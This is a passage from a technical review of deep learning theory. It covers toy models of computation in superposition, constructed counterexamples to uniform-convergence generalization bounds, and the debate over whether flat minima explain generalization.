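Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain network directly on this target and varied M. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. With random M, the loss fell as M's entries grew to about 0.03, then rose again. A network trained with the mixing term lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the term, so M had not simply helped training find a better solution to the intended task.

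The comparison with the obvious solution was also less informative than it seemed. That solution's loss is 1/12 (about 0.083) per active feature, because it ignores half the features and each ignored feature contributes 1/6 on average. This figure is correct only for M = 0. Bhagat and colleagues note that the baseline would need adjusting to be fair for the mixed task, but they did not work out the adjusted value.

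Sharing neurons could not have helped with the intended task, at least when one feature is active at a time. If only feature i is active, with a positive value t, the output is t times a fixed vector, because the network has no biases. The 100 vectors form a matrix A, whose rank is at most 50 because everything passes through 50 neurons. In a perfect network, A would be the 100 × 100 identity matrix, but any matrix of rank at most 50 differs from the identity by squared errors that add up to at least 50. The obvious solution has exactly 50 errors of 1, so it already reaches this minimum.

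The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained escape this limit because the ReLU on their outputs removes some of the interference. The mixing term avoids it differently, by changing the matrix the network has to approximate, for positive inputs, from the identity to I + M. The identity has the same strength in every direction, but I + M is weaker in some directions than in others, so giving up the weakest 50 adds less to the loss. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 strongest directions of I + M. But they could not fully reconstruct the mechanism, and the weights they derived from M by hand had a higher loss than the trained weights.

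### Changing the loss

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. With squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 features and ignored the rest, but with the fourth power it learned all of them about equally well.

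The rank calculation helps to explain the difference. Consider a network that returns half the correct value for every feature and leaks about 5% of the correct value into each of the 99 other outputs. Its squared errors add up to about 50, the same as for the obvious solution, with 25 from the halved values and 25 from the leaks. Its fourth-power errors add up to only about 6, compared with 50 for the obvious solution, because fourth powers penalize a few large errors much more than many small ones. The trained network went further, returning about 81% of the correct value while still leaking into other outputs.

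The exponent does not have to be four. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, and each spread the error evenly over the features.

This time the evidence came from the network's weights and activations as well as its loss. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights recover the feature from its set, approximately by inverting the input weights. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the strongest output.

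They also rebuilt the network from the list of sets and just three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a feature's set, another for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, whereas the obvious solution had about 28 times. Sets they designed themselves to overlap as little as possible did equally well. The remaining gap comes from variations in the individual weights, which they only partly understand.

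The trained sets resemble the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues used, although the trained network computes ReLUs of continuous values and theirs computes ANDs of zeros and ones. The result shows that gradient descent can reach computation in superposition from ordinary starting weights. But language models are not trained on the fourth power of an error, so the result gives little indication of how readily they would learn such a solution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network for the purpose that Braun and colleagues had in mind, as a test case with a known answer for methods that decompose networks.

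## Building a counterexample to a kind of proof: networks that uniform convergence cannot explain

Researchers can also use a toy model to test a proposed explanation of a known phenomenon, by building a simple case in which the phenomenon occurs but the explanation fails. Many of the theorems meant to explain why large networks do well on new data rely on a proof technique called uniform convergence. In a well-known example, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, built classifiers that do well on new data even though no theorem of this type, in its usual form, can show that they will.

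### Bounding every classifier at once

Let E(h) be the test error of a classifier h, and let Eₛ(h) be the share of examples in a dataset S that h mislabels. If S is the training set, E(h) − Eₛ(h) is the generalization gap. A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this gap.

The gap is easy to bound for a classifier that someone chose before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, a random draw of m examples gives

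|E(h) − Eₛ(h)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.043. The inequality does not apply to a trained classifier, because training selected it for its low error on S, so S is no longer a fair test of it.

Uniform convergence avoids this problem by bounding the gap for a whole class of classifiers at once, so the bound holds for whichever one training selects. The uniform convergence bound for a class H is the smallest ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, |E(h) − Eₛ(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H. If H contains N classifiers, replacing ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality with ln(2N/δ) gives a bound that holds for all of them. For a class of a million classifiers and the same 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.094.

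Neural networks belong to much larger classes. A small version of the image network Inception has 1,649,402 weights. If each weight has 32 bits, there are about 2 to the power 52.8 million possible networks. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula then gives a bound of about 19, which is vacuous because two error rates cannot differ by more than 1. Theorists have finer measures of a class than the number of its members, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

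### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that the finer measures fail too. The researchers replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. Since nothing connects the images to these labels, no network can do better than chance on new images. A small Inception network still fitted 100% of the training labels, and its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. With the real labels, the same network also fitted all the training images but classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

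The gap was therefore about 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the network and the training procedure is the same in both cases. It must be at least 90 points to be correct for the random labels, so it is of little use for the real ones. This rules out bounds based on the VC dimension of the whole network or on its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels.

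Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs with d dimensions. The proof concerns which functions a network can represent. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the experiment shows that gradient descent is not limited to the simple functions among these. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, the gap between training and test error would be small for random labels as well. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would be high too, but it was zero.

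The classical theorems are still true, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. Their conditions just don't hold for these networks. The theorems also concern guarantees that cover every possible distribution of data, and a network can do well on one distribution without such a guarantee. This left room for a narrower class, because the networks that gradient descent finds on real labels might be much simpler than the ones it finds on random labels. Theorists therefore turned to bounds that depend on the training algorithm and the data, usually through some measure of the size of the trained weights. (Others looked at different properties, such as sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the final weights.)

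### Bounds that grow with the dataset

Test error falls as the training set grows, and a bound that explains test error should fall with it. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this for networks of width 1,024 trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used one example per training step and stopped when the network scored the right class at least 10 above any other on 99% of the training images. With m training images, test error scaled as m^−0.43. Two published bounds, one by Peter Bartlett and colleagues and one by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6.

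Both bounds have √m in the denominator, which makes them shrink as data accumulates. But they are also proportional to the distance between the trained and starting weights, and to the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer's matrix can stretch a vector). In the experiment, the distance grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product grew roughly in proportion to m.

The growth depends on the training procedure. With 32 examples per step, the bounds did fall, but only as m to the power −0.23, about half the exponent for the test error. For a network with one wide hidden layer, they hardly changed. In all these settings, existing bounds did not fall as fast as the test error, but that alone would not discredit uniform convergence, since a better measure of the weights might give a better bound.

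### The tightest possible bound

To rule out every such improvement in a particular case, Nagarajan and Kolter defined a bound that no uniform convergence argument can beat. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a collection of possible training sets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ.
2. Keep only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from training sets in this collection.
3. Find the largest value of |E(h) − Eₛ(h)| for any kept classifier h and any dataset S in the collection.

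The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is the smallest one that any choice of collection can give. No more classifiers can be left out, because the bound would then no longer cover what the algorithm learns. In step 3, however, h need not be the classifier learned from S, so the bound also has to cover a classifier's error on datasets it was not trained on.

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for a learner whose generalization gap is tiny even though this bound is close to 1. Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input consists of a signal, which determines the label y = ±1, and D noise values that are independent of the label. In the simplest version, the signal is the number 2y/√m, and each noise value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step on each training example, with a learning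 rate of 1. Its signal weight is then 2√m, and its vector of noise weights is the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

Take m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The margin of an example is the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. It has three parts:

- The signal contributes 2√m × 2/√m = 4.
- On a training example, the example's own noise contributes its squared length, which is about D × 32/D = 32, because that noise is part of the weights.
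- The noise from the other training examples contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(m/D), or about 1.

The weights contain none of a new example's noise, so its margin is about 4, with a standard deviation of about 1. The margin is negative only when the random part is below −4, which happens about 4 times in 100,000, so the classifier generalizes very well.

Reversing the sign of every noise value in the training set S, while leaving the signals and labels unchanged, gives a set S′. The noise in each example of S′ points in the opposite direction to the noise that the classifier stored, so it contributes −32 instead of 32.

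| Example | Signal | Own noise | Other examples' noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set S | 4 | 32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| In the reversed set S′ | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every example in S′ wrong. Yet S′ has exactly the same distribution as S, because normally distributed noise is as likely to take any value as its negative.

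This defeats every choice of collection in step 1. If the collection leaves out at most 5% of datasets by probability, it also leaves out at most 5% of their reversed versions. For at least 90% of datasets, the collection then contains both S and S′. The classifier learned from S has a test error of about 0.00004 and an error of 1 on S′, so step 3 gives a result of at least 0.9999. Avoiding all such pairs would mean leaving out S or S′ every time, and therefore half of all datasets. (The published theorem requires more than 11 million noise dimensions for 1,000 examples because its proof uses generous constants, but the calculation above shows that one million is enough.)

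### Two spheres

The linear classifier's weights have a simple formula, which trained networks lack. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore repeated the construction with a network trained in the ordinary way, by stochastic gradient descent. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere an input was on. It had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, and they trained it on between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples. The test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples.

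They constructed S′ by moving each training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and switching its label. Both classes are spread evenly over their spheres, so S′ again has the same distribution as S. The trained network misclassified all of S′, even with the largest training sets. In most directions the decision boundary runs between the two spheres, but near a training point it bends far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side.

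This example shows that the effect can occur in a trained nonlinear network, although the evidence is a measurement and not a proof. The effect also depends on the task, because when Nagarajan and Kolter increased the outer radius to 2, the network made no errors on the test data or on S′, and the argument no longer worked. They also found that less of S′ is misclassified when the training set is too large for the network.

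They conjectured that large networks in general behave like these examples, with a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities that depend on the training set. The irregularities would rarely affect new inputs but would still spoil a uniform convergence bound. They showed this only for the cases they analysed, and noted that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

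### Which side of the gap fails

The examples show that two-sided uniform convergence, applied directly to the learned classifiers, cannot explain every case in which gradient descent generalizes well. A two-sided bound limits the absolute value |E(h) − Eₛ(h)|, and so limits how far the error on a dataset can lie above or below the test error.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the failure on S′, where a good classifier has high error, is the less important kind. To guarantee that a learned classifier is good, one only has to rule out a bad classifier having low error on its training data. A one-sided bound, which limits E(h) − Eₛ(h) without the absolute value, is enough for that.

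In the linear example, the one-sided bound is tiny. Every classifier that the algorithm is likely to learn has a test error of about 0.00004, so its test error cannot exceed its error on any dataset by more than that. But this argument relies on the test errors being small, which the bound was supposed to explain. A useful one-sided bound would have to be derived from some other property of the classifiers.

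Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged that their result would not apply to one-sided bounds, but said that existing techniques bound both sides and that they knew of no easy way to make these techniques purely one-sided. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, are more optimistic about the techniques, some of which can give much tighter bounds on the side that matters. But they prove that one-sided uniform convergence fails in a regression problem with many irrelevant inputs, as Lijia Zhou and colleagues had conjectured. The class in this problem contains all linear predictors whose weights are no larger than the learned ones, including some that the algorithm would never produce. As the problem grows, the worst one-sided gap in this class goes to infinity, even though the learned predictor does well.

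Bartlett and Long also proved a negative result about error bounds for linear regression with more dimensions than examples. In their setting, many choices of weights fit the noisy training data perfectly, and the algorithm picks the smallest. They considered bounds that depend only on the learned predictor, the number of examples and the confidence level, and that do not worsen too quickly as data is added. They showed that any such bound that is valid for a broad range of distributions must sometimes stay above a fixed constant while the predictor's excess error over the best possible predictor goes to zero.

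Their proof compares two situations. In one, inputs never repeat, so fitting the noise in the training labels does little harm on new inputs. In the other, all inputs come from a fixed list not much longer than the training set. Many test inputs therefore also appeared in training, and on those the predictor repeats the noise it memorized. Bartlett and Long arranged the two situations so that the algorithm learns the same kinds of predictors in both. A bound that depends only on the predictor cannot distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one, so it has to be large in both. Unlike the argument from S′, this one applies however the bound was proved.

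### Bounding a modified classifier

Uniform convergence can still contribute to an explanation if one applies it to something other than the learned classifier. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies it to a modified version of the classifier, called a surrogate, and then separately bounds how much the surrogate and the original differ in training error and in test error.

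They demonstrate this on a simplified relative of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the learner labels every string correctly except the opposites of its training strings, in which every bit is flipped. With 40 bits and 1,000 training strings, it is wrong on less than one string in a billion. But it is almost certain to be wrong on all the flipped training strings, which have the same distribution as the originals, so two-sided uniform convergence gives a bound close to 1. (The learner is artificial, since it has the correct labels built in.)

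The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string and fills them in at random whenever it classifies an input. On average, its test error equals the learner's. But apart from rare coincidences, it is wrong on a given flipped training string only if the random bits match all k missing bits, which has probability 2^−k. For k = 20, Negrea and colleagues' theorem limits the original learner's expected generalization gap to about 0.7%.

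The obvious surrogate for the linear classifier is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has a single weight, so uniform convergence gives a good bound for it. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this surrogate and objected that it would not fully explain why the original classifier does well. It leaves unexplained why the noise weights do no harm on new data. In the worked example, the explanation is that they change a new example's margin by only about 1, which is calculated without uniform convergence. Negrea and colleagues similarly describe their method as dividing the explanation into a part that uniform convergence provides and a part that it does not, so the two positions are compatible.

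A badly chosen surrogate makes the method trivial. For example, if the surrogate ignores the training data, its class has only one member, and the bound on the original just restates the quantity to be explained.

### Bounding only the predictors that fit the data

Another repair keeps the learned predictor but restricts the bound to interpolators, meaning predictors with zero error on the dataset in question. The bound then doesn't have to cover pairs like the one in the argument from S′, which matches a classifier with a dataset on which it is always wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggested this restriction, and Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that it works for linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

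In their setting, the correct answer is a linear function of the input with weights w*, plus noise of variance σ². There are more dimensions than examples. Let T be the total variance of the inputs, leaving aside a few directions with high variance if necessary. Koehler and colleagues proved that every interpolator whose weights have length at most B has a test loss of at most about B²T/m. They also showed that if the inputs vary in far more directions than there are examples, the shortest interpolating weights have a length of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(m/T). Substituting this for B gives

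test loss ≤ about (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/m))².

As m grows with T fixed, the right-hand side approaches σ², the lowest test loss any predictor can have. With σ² = ‖w*‖² = 0.5, T = 1 and 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 0.51. The bound holds for every interpolator with short weights, so it also supports the view that the low loss is due to short weights rather than some other property of the predictor the algorithm selects.

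This result also limits an argument that Sterkenburg and colleagues make against classical bounds. They argue that any bound on the generalization gap must be vacuous for a predictor that fits noisy data perfectly, because the gap is at least as large as the noise level, however much data there is. But a bound close to the noise level is informative, because it shows that the predictor is nearly as good as possible. Koehler and colleagues explain that the result does not conflict with Bartlett and Long's theorem, because the theorem covers only bounds that don't use the training error.

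Koehler and colleagues expected similar bounds to hold for other data but proved them only for normally distributed inputs. Their predictors are also linear, so the result is itself a possibility claim about deep networks. It shows that uniform convergence can, at least in some settings, explain why a predictor that has fitted noise does well on new data.

### Other routes since 2025

Some recent work starts from the failure of uniform convergence. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) derives a lower bound on accuracy from what a network can represent. The bound applies to networks that minimize or nearly minimize the training loss, and it shows that very large ones can generalize given enough data. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) instead calculates the expected generalization gap from how strongly each training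 example affects the network's output on that same example. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), had already introduced a technique that estimates test error from unlabelled data rather than bounding it.

Researchers still prove uniform bounds. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks*, proved a uniform bound that does not depend on the size of the network. On MNIST, it came within 22% of the true test error on average. But they constructed the weights explicitly, without gradient descent, and the construction works only when there are no more training examples than input dimensions, which for MNIST means at most 784. Such a bound covers networks designed to fit the data, whereas the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised is about networks found by training. Ebtekar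 and colleagues, who list both negative and encouraging results, consider it still unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks.

A common alternative is algorithmic stability, which bounds the gap by how much the learned function changes when one training example changes. It needs no bound over a whole class, and Nagarajan and Kolter named it as a promising replacement. But stability may also have limits. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) examines when stability cannot explain why a network generalizes well, as Nagarajan and Kolter did for uniform convergence.

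## Building a counterexample to a measure: rescaled networks and flat minima

Some explanations of generalization claim, without giving a bound, that trained networks with a certain property do well on new data. The best-known of these says that networks generalize because training finds flat minima, where the loss rises only slowly as the weights change. A network with two weights is enough to show that flatness, as people usually measured it, cannot determine how well a network generalizes.

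### Why flat minima might generalize

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. The idea became popular after 2016, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that training on large batches of examples led to sharper minima and worse test results.

The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, as in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026). Moving the weights a distance δ from a minimum in the most sharply curved direction raises the loss by about λδ²/2. For the loss to rise by less than 0.01, the weights must stay within about 0.07 of the minimum in that direction if λ = 4, and within 0.01 if λ = 200.

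*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarizes the traditional argument for flat minima. A network at a flat minimum still works with coarsely rounded weights, so it has a short description. It is simple in that sense, and simple models are less likely to overfit.

### One function, two sharpnesses

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged on every input.

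Take the network w₂·ReLU(w₁x) and fit it to the single point x = 1, y = 1 with squared error. For positive w₁ the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², the same as for the two-weight linear network discussed earlier, and every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a global minimum. The Hessian there has the rows (2w₂², 2) and (2, 2w₁²). One eigenvalue is 0, because the loss stays at zero along the curve of minima. The other is

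λ = 2(w₁² + w₂²).

This is 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1), yet both networks compute ReLU(x), so they have the same test error on any data.

Dinh and colleagues proved that the same trick can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large for any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network where the Hessian is not zero. Two other definitions of flatness have similar problems. Keskar and colleagues used the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. For a distance of 0.1, that is about 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 1 at (10, 0.1), where a step of 0.1 is enough to set w₂ to zero. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the size of the connected region where the loss stays low. In the example, this region is a band around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The band narrows as w₁ grows, but its area is infinite, so all the minima count as equally flat.

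Rescaling can make this network as sharp as we like, but it cannot bring λ below 4, because w₁² + w₂² is at least 2 when w₁w₂ = 1.

### What the example leaves standing

The two networks refute the claims that raw sharpness determines how well a network generalizes and that a network must be at a flat minimum to generalize well. They don't refute claims about the networks that training produces, since nobody trained the network at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues acknowledged the observation that, among minima found by standard algorithms, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. They concluded that flatness needs a more careful definition. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples "pathological" and says that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in practice.

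There is good reason to expect training to favour flat minima, whether or not they generalize better. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from it in the sharpest direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.6 at (1, 1), so the weights settle there. At (10, 0.1) it is about −19, so even a tiny deviation grows and the weights move away. Gradient descent can settle only where λ is below 2/η. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that gradient descent on the full dataset drives the sharpness λ up to this threshold, while the noise from small batches typically keeps it lower. The review takes this as support for the flat-minima account. This behaviour explains why training finds flat minima, but a link between flatness and test error needs separate evidence.

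### Thousands of trained networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, looked for that evidence by comparing more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main experiment varied seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, with three values for each, and trained the resulting 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. They stopped training each network at the same low loss, because differences in training loss would otherwise have helped to predict the test error.

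Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A measure would score 0.362 just by tracking a network's depth, even if it were otherwise random, so they also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in a single setting and averaged the results. The depth measure gets only 0.11 on this second score.

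| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ when one setting varies |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, each weight perturbed in proportion to its size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness, weights perturbed regardless of size | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True generalization gap plus noise (standard deviation 0.02) | 0.714 | 0.487 |

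A τ of 0.484 means the best sharpness measure ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. Its τ was lowest, at 0.148, when the networks differed only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. Jiang and colleagues called sharpness promising but cautioned that they had tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory of generalization should hold across the whole range of conditions it is meant for, and that a good average can hide conditions where the theory always fails. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as four layers and five. For each setting they trained ten networks, which gives 100 pairs of networks, and they counted how often a measure wrongly predicted which network would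 generalize better, leaving out comparisons where the difference in test error was within the noise.

Across 1.6 million such rankings, each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time. One flatness measure correctly predicted the effect of going from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Most measures handled changes in training set size well. So none of the measures works under all the conditions tested, though a measure may still be reliable for one kind of change.

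Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a quantity can predict test error without influencing it. A linear classifier classifies inputs by the sign of its output, so multiplying all its weights by ten doesn't change its decisions. Yet for a support vector machine, which picks the shortest weight vector that separates the training data by a fixed margin, the length of that vector gives a valid bound on the error. This connection comes from the training rule, and rescaling the weights after training breaks it. Rescaling a ReLU network breaks the connection between sharpness and test error in the same way.

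### A measure that ignores rescaling

One repair is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size, which gives adaptive sharpness. If w₁ changes by a fraction s₁ and w₂ by a fraction s₂, the loss in the two-weight example becomes

((1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) − 1)².

This is the same at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), and the largest eigenvalue with respect to s₁ and s₂ is 4 at both. The objection from rescaling therefore does not apply. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that this also holds for the multiplicative rescalings of modern architectures, and then tests whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in larger models.

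Flatter networks mostly did not generalize better. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual images such as sketches. For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, errors on one difficult set of sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness was never above 0.04.

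Andriushchenko and colleagues considered three possible reasons for this: the models were transformers instead of convolutional networks, the datasets were much larger than in earlier studies, and sharpness may need to be measured closer to a global minimum. They therefore trained 200 ResNets, which are convolutional, and 200 vision transformers on the smaller CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. Across all the ResNets, the correlations were only 0.30 and −0.36. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation.

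Sharpness instead correlated with the learning rate, and minima were flatter at higher rates. A high learning rate often helps when training from scratch but can damage a pretrained model's useful features, so flatter minima can accompany either good or bad results.

Their toy model suggests that no single definition of sharpness would be right for all data. In a diagonal linear network, each input has two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and the network multiplies the input by βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The solution β = (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than β = (½, ½, ½, ½) by the average-case measure, because the sums are 1 and 2, but sharper by the worst-case measure, because the largest entries are 1 and ½. Which of them generalizes better depends on whether the correct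 answer involves few inputs or many.

### Flat networks that memorize

A network can also be as flat as possible and still generalize badly. Wen, Li and Ma proved this for a version of XOR in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023). The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

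One solution has four hidden units and is right on every input:

ReLU(u + v − 1) + ReLU(−u − v − 1) − ReLU(u − v − 1) − ReLU(v − u − 1).

Another has one hidden unit for each training example x⁽ⁱ⁾, with correct output yᵢ:

Σᵢ yᵢ·ReLU(x⁽ⁱ⁾·x − d + 1).

The dot product x⁽ⁱ⁾·x is d if x is the training example x⁽ⁱ⁾ and at most d − 2 otherwise, so each unit outputs 1 on its own example and 0 on everything else. The network therefore fits the training data perfectly and outputs 0 on all new inputs. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it is wrong on practically all of the roughly one billion possible inputs.

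The two networks are equally flat. When a network fits the data perfectly, this kind of sharpness is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. In both networks, exactly one hidden unit is active on each training example, and the gradient has the same length. With the best rescaling of the layers, the sharpness is 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30, which is the minimum for any network that fits the data.

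The memorizing network depends on its biases. Without them, a hidden unit that is active on an input x is inactive on −x, so it responds to at most half of all inputs and cannot be made to respond to just one. Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest networks without biases do generalize, given somewhat more than d training examples.

They also trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. They used d = 30 and 100 examples, and added two architectures with simplified forms of normalization, which rescales the hidden units' activations.

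| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did the network trained with SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but did much worse on new data. In the network with layer normalization, SAM found a solution that generalizes, even though equally flat solutions exist that only memorize the training data. Wen and colleagues had expected SAM to fail there and concluded that it must do something besides reduce sharpness. Their theorems cover only a few small architectures, but counterexamples in those are enough to refute a general claim that the flattest networks generalize.

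### Could any measure work everywhere?

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no formula using only the training set and the learned function can accurately estimate test error across all learning algorithms and all data. The result holds when the class of functions is rich enough compared with the number of examples.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, the function class can label them in every possible way, and a learned function h fits a training set of 50 of them. If the algorithm always outputs h and h happens to be correct, its error is 0. If the algorithm instead picked h at random from all the functions that fit, h is wrong on about half of the 50 unseen inputs, so its error is about 0.25. The formula uses only h and the training set, which are the same in both cases, so it gives the same estimate,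 which must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

A formula that also takes the algorithm into account could tell these two cases apart. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm does well on certain kinds of data, such as some parity functions, no formula can reliably estimate its error on all data. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the data or algorithms for which it is meant to be accurate.

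They acknowledge that how much this matters for sharpness is debatable. The first result treats every labelling of the inputs as equally possible, but most labellings of a set of photographs are meaningless. They add that sharpness might still be a good guide for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent from random starting weights.

### Work since 2025

Researchers still disagree about how much flatness explains about generalization. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalization. They suggest that some functions need sharper minima. In their small classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes increased sharpness even when the network generalized perfectly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025)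 reports that minima found with a lot of data look sharp on the loss surface of a smaller dataset but generalize better than the flat minima found there.

*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes evidence in favor of flatness from an experiment by Ting Han and colleagues on grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Relative flatness, a measure designed to be unaffected by rescaling, consistently predicted when generalization began. Pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalization considerably. This delay is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from an intervention during training, but it does not show that flatness is necessary.

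*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) offers an explanation in which flatness affects only speed. In its two-layer ReLU network, memorizing and generalizing solutions can be equally flat, but a memorizing solution can be stable under gradient descent and unstable under SAM, so SAM may leave it sooner.

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, 2026) revisits the rescaling problem for two-layer networks that learn a function of a few directions in the input. Some networks fit the data but do not generalize, and no rescaling can bring them close to the lowest possible sharpness. The floor of 4 in the two-weight example is the same kind of limit, because it depends on the function and no choice of α can remove it. At least in this setting, comparing a network's flatness with that of the flattest possible solution can therefore give information about generalization.

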